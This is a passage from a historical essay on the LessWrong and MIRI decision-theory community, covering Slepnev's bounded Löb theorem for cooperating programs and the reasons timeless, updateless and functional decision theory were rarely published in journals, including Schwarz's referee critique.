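Slepnev also returned to programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other. *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) begins with a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If one player switches to a different program, the opponent's program defects, and with the payoffs given above for Stiennon's agents, the player who switched gets at most 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

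For programs that search for proofs, Slepnev had needed a long argument in 2010 because Löb's theorem says nothing about the length of proofs. He now set out to prove a general version with limits. He began with Gödel's second theorem. Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. Slepnev's bounded version says that there is a computable function f such that, for any number n:

If T proves in n symbols that "T has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols", then T is inconsistent.

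The proof uses a program, R, that behaves much like an agent with a diagonal step. The functions g and f are chosen so that g(n) is much larger than n, and f(n) is much larger than an exponential of g(n).

1. R searches all proofs in T up to g(n) symbols for a proof that R prints something or a proof that it prints nothing. If it finds one, it does the opposite. If it finds neither, it prints nothing.
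2. If R found such a proof, T would contradict itself, because a step-by-step record of R's run would prove the opposite. This record is short enough for the contradiction to fit within f(n) symbols.
3. By assumption, T proves in n symbols that it has no contradiction of that length. It therefore proves, in slightly more than n symbols, that R finds nothing and so prints nothing.
4. That proof is shorter than g(n), so R finds it and prints something. T is therefore inconsistent.

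The bounded version of Löb's theorem follows from this. For any statement P:

If T proves in n symbols that "if T proves P within f(n) symbols, then P", then T proves P.

The derivation adds to T the assumption that P is false. The new system has a short proof that it contains no short proof of a contradiction, because such a proof would amount to a short proof of P, which would make P true. By the bounded version of Gödel's theorem, the new system is inconsistent, so T proves P.

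If P is the statement that the two programs return the same value, this theorem replaces Slepnev's long 2010 argument. The proof of P must also be short enough for the programs to find, and Slepnev estimated that its length grows roughly in proportion to n.

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem arises in the same way as the cooperation between the two programs. In each case, a program acts on a proof in a way that makes the proved statement true, and Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists. The two programs cooperate because their designer chose a statement that leads to a good outcome when they make it true.

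Slepnev called his proofs tentative and credited their main ideas to others, ultimately to the logicians J. Barkley Rosser and either Saul Kripke or Georg Kreisel. One reader filled in the missing details of the bounded Gödel proof and found no errors. Another pointed to earlier work by the logician Pavel Pudlák, which Slepnev said was almost exactly what he had wanted.

Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited computing resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), also proves that agents with such limits can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable.

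## Why so little of the work was formally published

From 2009 to 2012 the participants presented nearly all of their theories and proofs in forum posts, comments and emails. They wrote a few longer pieces, but neither timeless nor updateless decision theory seems to have appeared in a journal in those years. The participants gave several reasons for this, which differ by theory.

### Yudkowsky's priorities

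In December 2009, four months after Yudkowsky outlined TDT, someone on LessWrong asked whether he had ever published in a mathematics journal. He had not, and a critic cited the academic rule that unpublished work doesn't count. Someone also called TDT "vaporware" because no full account of it existed, even on a web page, and asked what Yudkowsky would leave behind if a bus hit him the next day.

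Yudkowsky answered that he had little patience for such a rule and would ignore a company that applied it to its own internal journals. He was glad others at the institute were trying to publish, but he thought anyone working directly on friendly AI should make a habit of not spending time on appearances. He also doubted that a journal paper would satisfy his critics. They had first told him to invent something new, then to get it into a journal. If he did, he expected them to ask for prominent supporters, and then for the agreement of the whole field.

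Nesov thought the format mattered less than either side assumed. Plenty of influential work had circulated informally, he said, but readers need a clear, self-contained explanation that they can follow without doing their own research. Dai agreed, and mentioned that a cryptographic design he had released only on a mailing list and his home page had received more than eighty citations. But in 2024 he recalled that b-money, his early proposal for a digital currency, had received only one academic citation in a decade.

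Dai pointed out that the institute's donors could not judge the research for themselves. Yudkowsky conceded that this was fair but said some things had a higher priority, "which is why I'm writing that book and not a TDT paper".

Dai's more basic complaint was that he had understood TDT well enough to take ideas from it, but not well enough to look for mistakes. He thought a scientific description should be detailed enough for readers to find any flaws in the idea. Anyone trying to reconstruct a flawed theory from an outline would get stuck, and would not know whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's.

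Yudkowsky replied that the outline should let someone with the right background get as far as he had, and no further. He had written the choice rule as an equation, but the equation contained a black box. He also could not yet formalise the logical part of his causal graphs to Pearl's standard. He could have made the theory look more finished by using Greek letters for its main ideas. He thought causal decision theorists had done that, and had hidden from themselves how much work was left.

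Yudkowsky's priorities therefore explain why he wrote no paper in 2009, but a paper written then would also have lacked a central part.

### The timeless decision theory manuscript

Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript on TDT was 111 pages long when it came out. One reader gave up after about 25 pages and skipped ahead to the section "The timeless decision procedure". Yudkowsky begins that section with a long sentence describing the procedure, then postpones the formal presentation to add further steps. The reader never found the formal presentation. The manuscript ended with a note that it "was cut off here" and a bibliography with one entry, a chapter from a 1978 collection. Another reader noticed that the bibliography omitted Pearl's *Causality*, which Yudkowsky cites in the text. By June 2011 a cleaned-up version had replaced the note with three pages of references, but the text had hardly changed.

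One reader found the manuscript very smooth to read and praised its explanation of why causal graphs are useful. The same reader thought it rambled, used science-fiction arguments that would seem out of place in a philosophy paper, and made no formal advance on what forum members already knew. Another reader, who was writing his own document on decision theory, was disappointed by the lack of rigour and slightly relieved that Yudkowsky hadn't beaten him to anything.

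Others compared the manuscript with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of warning signs that a claimed solution to a famous problem is wrong. The signs include not using the standard mathematical typesetting software, ignoring earlier work and spending a lot of space on standard material. The reader who had given up defended Yudkowsky against the charge of ignoring earlier work, because he does discuss CDT and EDT and concentrates on where his theory departs from them. This reader also thought Yudkowsky had to explain why anyone needs a new theory, since most people outside philosophy don't believe there is a problem, but that he didn't need to do it at such length.

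The long explanations helped some people. Another reader finished the manuscript intending to take one box in Newcomb's problem but refuse the gum in Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, where chewing gum protects everyone's throat a little but people with a harmful gene are more likely to chew it. Someone suggested imagining that another person makes the choice for you. You would be glad if they made you chew the gum, because it lowers your risk whichever gene you have, but angry if they made you take both boxes, because you would miss the million. The reader was persuaded to chew the gum, and then constructed a harder case in which the gene still influences even people who have read the study, so that decision theorists who argue for chewing always carry it.

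Someone also asked whether Yudkowsky could get a PhD for the manuscript. The reply was that it didn't belong to any one department. A computer science doctorate would take the equivalent of about four published papers and a dissertation of about 200 pages, along with other requirements that universities do not like to waive.

### Two shorter accounts

McAllister calls his formal restatement of Dai's theory "just a more-pedantic version" of Dai's posts and says he removed almost all of the motivation. A philosopher who read it without having read the forum posts would learn what the agent computes but not why anyone would want such an agent.

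In March 2012 Patrick LaVictoire, writing as orthonormal (2012), posted *Decision Theories*, a primer of about ten minutes' reading for newcomers who wondered why LessWrong members kept talking about decision theory. It explains how causal decision theory (CDT) works and where it seems to go wrong, and introduces the newer theories only briefly.

A short account was hard to write because, almost three years after Dai's first post, readers still disagreed about how to state the central idea. One commenter tried to summarize it in a sentence, saying that you decide a logical fact, namely what the program that is you will output. Another replied that the word "logical" added nothing, because you could equally talk about the physical event of making a decision, as long as you worked out what that event implies about the decisions of your near-copies.

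### Slepnev's dislike of articles

Slepnev's results were more ready for publication because he had definite algorithms and proofs. He started writing some of them up as a full-length article, but found the work "really pointless and unpleasant" and could not get through a paragraph without thinking how much he hated it.

He gave two reasons. He enjoyed finding short proofs, but he could not tell in advance which steps would confuse readers, and he disliked guessing. He thought it might work better to post a draft on the forum and correct it as comments came in. His bigger objection was that journals seemed to require padding. He admired a 1950 paper in which the mathematician John Nash never explained why the subject mattered, and he assumed journals would reject anything he wrote that way.

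Muehlhauser offered to solve both problems. He and two other forum members would polish the article and add what Slepnev called fluff and Muehlhauser called "explanatory, clarifying, context-setting stuff". They would only need to talk with Slepnev enough to understand the results. Another commenter suggested finding someone near the institute who could act as an interpreter in person. Slepnev said he would try again. Others eventually published the best-known development of his programs, the 2014 paper on robust cooperation.

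Dai had been put off formal publication much earlier. As an intern at a corporate research laboratory, he had found a simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic method. He spent a month or two writing it up in academic style, with help from a former professor, and submitted it to a leading conference. The reviewers wrote short comments, and he thought none of them had understood the main idea. His mentor was not surprised and suggested sending it elsewhere. Dai decided instead to post his ideas to mailing lists, where interested people would answer at once.

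### Fears about publishing

Slepnev also hesitated because he had given a lot of weight to Dai's opinion that publishing UDT might be dangerous. Dai had since told him privately that logical uncertainty was the really dangerous topic, and that Slepnev's mathematical work usefully distracted people from it. When Muehlhauser asked Dai about this, he said the remark about distraction had been a joke. He also warned against taking his views on the subject too seriously, because he was confused and part of him just wanted the puzzles solved as soon as possible.

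Dai was least sure how other researchers would respond. If the institute remained closely associated with UDT, it could use the theory to draw attention to the risks of AI. But he thought it more likely that academics would either ignore UDT or adopt it and drop the concern about AI. In the second case, people would enter the field because it was a good source of technical results, or would use the idea to make their own AI programs do something interesting. He did not claim to understand academia well, and accepted that people who expected the institute to benefit might be right.

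A commenter in 2012 also recalled several discussions of the risks of publishing the work at all. The commenter wondered whether the institute was aiming the work at philosophers because they were far from anyone who might build the theory into a machine.

Fear of misuse cannot explain much, though. Dai, Slepnev and Nesov had already posted their main ideas on a public forum, where any AI researcher could read them. In the December 2009 argument, Yudkowsky described TDT as one of the few parts of his work he could discuss openly. The fear may have made Slepnev less willing to finish an article he already disliked writing. Academics mostly ignored UDT, so Dai's first forecast proved more accurate than his second.

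### Paying a philosopher to write the paper

In 2012 the institute tried another approach, awarding $20,000 to Rachael Briggs, an academic philosopher, for an introductory paper on TDT. Muehlhauser described the grant on the forum as an example of what donors' money could buy. He thought the paper would take even someone as skilled as Briggs many months, because it had to compress about 200 pages of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal would accept.

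Some readers thought the price, between $670 and $1,000 a page, was high. One reader replied that his own recent paper for the US Department of Defense had cost $2,000 a page, of which he had received about a quarter. Another thought $20,000 was a lot for just a publication, but good value if the institute wanted philosophers to take it seriously, because one paper by Briggs would attract far more attention than dozens by other people.

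The institute wanted the research to appear in one of several listed journals, and a reader pointed out that even a good author can't guarantee that. The American Educational Research Association offered up to $20,000 for a one-year project and required only an article fit to submit. Someone else proposed a public prize for the best paper, open to economists, statisticians and computer scientists as well as philosophers, and suggested spending $10,000 on each method to see which worked better.

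Another reader asked what would happen if Briggs decided after a few months that the theory was wrong. Several people thought this might be the most valuable result, since the institute could stop wasting its time. A sceptic doubted the institute would give up TDT just because one philosopher could not make it work. Muehlhauser said he wanted to get the arguments into a form that people could attack rigorously, and that anyone who did this would have done at least half of the institute's work for it.

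Briggs does not seem to have published a paper on TDT, and it is unclear what happened to the grant. Five years later, the institute's own researchers wrote the introduction for philosophers.

### Armstrong's seven journals

Armstrong did try to publish anthropic decision theory, his version of UDT for puzzles such as the twenty rooms. When Slepnev asked why people should talk about it instead of UDT, Armstrong agreed that it was only a fragment of UDT. He said he had presented it separately because people who worked on anthropic problems could accept its assumptions without accepting all of UDT, and he hoped it would lure them towards the full theory.

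Armstrong submitted the paper to seven journals: *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some rejected it outright and others asked for revisions, which he made. The paper came close to acceptance a few times, but every journal eventually rejected it. Some reviewers thought it wasn't important enough. Others were committed to treating the subject as a question about probabilities and disliked an approach based on decisions. Reviewers also criticised the explanations, but disagreed about what was wrong with them.

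Armstrong concluded that the paper did not fit any existing specialism. Many philosophers worked on what probability an observer should assign to being in a given situation, but few or none worked on how that observer should act. To those working on probabilities, he was answering the wrong question while claiming that theirs was meaningless. He admitted he had not cited the work on probability and decision theory that might have supported this claim.

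Dai thought that experts should be able to recognise a good paper on their subject without waiting for anonymous reviewers. Someone replied that the subject attracts many cranks and people who repeat ideas that philosophers have already refuted. Dai had run a mailing list on the subject and had not found cranks hard to deal with. Another participant, who had had better experiences with journals and knew people who published regularly, thought that finding out what a journal's readers want is hard work but makes a paper stronger. This participant also thought that work outside the mainstream is probably harder to publish.

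### What philosophers already had

In 2024 Dai remarked on the forum that almost no professional philosopher had spoken well of his ideas, and asked how large academia's blind spots were. One commenter said that philosophers did not discuss UDT because nobody had published a paper on it and it was not a rigorous proposal. The commenter quoted the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had said in an interview that it was unclear whether the new theories were real competitors or only "intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

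The commenter also thought that philosophers already had parts of the theory:

- In 1990 Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice". A resolute agent carries out the plan that it preferred at the start, even if it would choose differently on looking at the situation afresh.
- Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", published in 2010, is close to UDT in its refusal to update. It has a causal and an evidential version, and each evaluates whole plans by the agent's initial beliefs.
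- Wolfgang Spohn published a version of CDT in 2012 on which causal theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

An older parallel is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier argued that it can be rational to adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and that it is then rational to act on that disposition even when defecting would leave one better off.

Another commenter found it telling that people who admired UDT did not know of such work, even though the standard online encyclopedia of philosophy has a section on resolute choice. If academia had blind spots, academics could fairly ask how much LessWrong's members had overlooked.

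Dai replied that these were only components. Meacham's and Spohn's articles both came out after his own post of August 2009, and he knew of no earlier work that combined updatelessness with the idea that an agent chooses the output of an algorithm. He relied partly on the institute's researchers, who had searched the literature for their own paper and would have told him if they had found anything very similar. After looking again, he agreed that Meacham's theory amounted to EDT or CDT without updating. A journal had received one of the articles in 2008, so the publication dates do not fully settle who had the idea first.

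Nobody in the discussion cited an earlier theory with both features, so Dai's claim to have combined them first seems sound. But philosophers had known about resolute choice for almost twenty years, and according to the first commenter most of them considered it irrational or incoherent, which helps explain why the combination did not excite them.

The same commenter doubted that philosophers shared Dai's intuitions, and had seen no good argument for paying in counterfactual mugging. Dai said he was not certain that a person should pay, but was more confident that we should build AIs that do. The commenter thought that forum members often confused three questions that could have different answers: whether updatelessness is rational, whether to build an updateless AI, and whether advanced AIs will make themselves updateless.

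Dai also said he had never written the paper himself because he disliked academic writing and because neither he nor anyone else had found a rigorous version of UDT without serious open problems. People on LessWrong had been excited at first because the theory seemed to solve many problems at once, but had then kept finding new problems with no clear solution. He had expected at least some academics to go through the same stages, and now wondered whether they had never been excited because they had foreseen the problems.

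### The papers of 2017

By the time the institute's researchers wrote for philosophers, they had renamed their approach functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. In 2017 MIRI announced "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and the institute's Nate Soares. The *Journal of Philosophy* later accepted it.

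The title refers to a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. Suppose Death predicts people's movements very well and fleeing costs a little money. If a man who follows CDT expects to stay, he infers Death will be in Damascus and wants to flee. Once he expects to flee, he infers Death will be in Aleppo and wants to stay, so he can't settle on either. A man who follows FDT reasons that Death's forecast depends on his own decision function, so he will meet Death in whichever city he chooses. He therefore stays and saves the cost of the journey.

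Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, came out the same year. According to Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, they did not call the theory UDT because they thought that name was less likely to catch on, and because people were by then using it for several theories. Some people also took "UDT" to include a view about anthropic probabilities, which Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to leave aside. They presented FDT with causal graphs so that philosophers would find it easier to follow.

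As Soares remembers it, Dai declined to be a co-author partly because he did not accept the paper's emphasis on causal graphs. Dai hoped for a theory in which the agent conditions on its decision, as in EDT, while being uncertain about logical facts. Soares said he had tried to make the formal definition general enough to allow this, but cautioned that he did not want to speak for Dai. Dai and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same issue in August 2009.

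The simplification led people to understand FDT differently. Bensinger meant it to cover theories of both kinds, as long as the agent identifies with its algorithm and does not update. But Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, had understood FDT as CDT without updating, and Abram Demski, a researcher at the institute, thought FDT need not be updateless at all. Bensinger conceded that the paper had glossed over many interesting details to begin closing the gap with mainstream philosophers.

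It also left open the old problem of what would follow if a fixed function gave a different output. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* quotes passages from both papers acknowledging this.

### Schwarz's referee report

Schwarz refereed the longer paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended inviting the authors to resubmit after major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He published his comments in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory was having trouble in academic philosophy. He denied that the trouble was due to the authors being outsiders. He noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He thought the paper made a significant point but was not clear or accurate enough, misdescribed its relation to the existing literature and did not support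 its main claims with coherent arguments.

Schwarz complained that the authors kept changing what they asked the reader to suppose. Sometimes it was that the agent takes one box, and sometimes that FDT recommends taking one box. The difference matters in blackmail cases. FDT favours refusing to pay because people who would refuse rarely receive a demand. This reason depends on cases in which there is no demand, so the agent has nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised the authors to use only the second supposition.

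The supposition that functional decision theory (FDT) recommends an act is mathematically false whenever FDT does not recommend it. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Schwarz asked what kind of reasoning should be used instead. He also asked whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer in one problem, we should hold its answers to other problems fixed. If those answers can change too, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

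Slepnev and Nesov had worked on this difficulty from 2010 to 2012 and had an answer for simple worlds. The referee would not have found that answer in the 2017 paper's causal graphs.

Schwarz also found that the version he read did not mention Gauthier or Justin Fisher, whose "disposition-based decision theory" he thought very similar to the paper's theory. He considered its criticisms of CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. The paper treated the failure of both theories as universally accepted, although defenders of each deny that their theory gives wrong answers in the standard cases.

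Besides objecting to the paper, Schwarz thought the theory was wrong. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, which Schwarz called insane, though he admitted that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises. In another example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having them, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT.

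Schwarz suggested that anyone who wants to build agents that resist blackmail and cooperate should change what the agents care about instead of how they decide. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two copies each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. If each copy minds the other's sentence as much as its own, staying silent reduces the total from ten years to two when the other is silent, and leaves it at ten when the other confesses. An agent that follows CDT can therefore stay silent. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought such situations practically never arise.

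A reader objected that a perfect predictor would make most of Schwarz's examples impossible, since it would never blackmail someone who was certain to refuse. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors that are reliable but fallible. He granted that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average than those who follow CDT. But he thought a better test was to compare the two theories across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems had arisen, and he expected CDT to do better on that test.

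### Later views

Some participants came to regret not engaging with academics earlier. One, who had mostly stopped working on the subject, had once thought peer review was pleasant but unnecessary. He now advised joining the academic conversation on its own terms, as he had done at a conference in Cambridge. Dai was not convinced, since judging by citations, no academic had taken up the ideas that the participants presented there two years earlier. He also worried that if the group became more like academia, it might lose whatever had let it find those ideas.

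In 2025 and 2026, forum members again discussed why the institute had worked on decision theory. One answer was that the odd advice CDT and EDT gave pointed to a basic misunderstanding of how decisions work, which academic philosophers were well placed to examine. Another participant said that in the institute's position fifteen years earlier, he would have invested quite a lot in the subject in case it turned out to be fairly straightforward. It did not, and even quite smart people still disagreed about basic points that had no formal description.

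Dai had by then become more cautious about his own theory. When his decision not to invest in the AI company Anthropic came up in a discussion, he said he did not endorse using FDT or UDT to judge such a choice, because he was too confused about how to apply them. He relied mostly on a mixture of other views, including common-sense ethics and standard game theory based on CDT.
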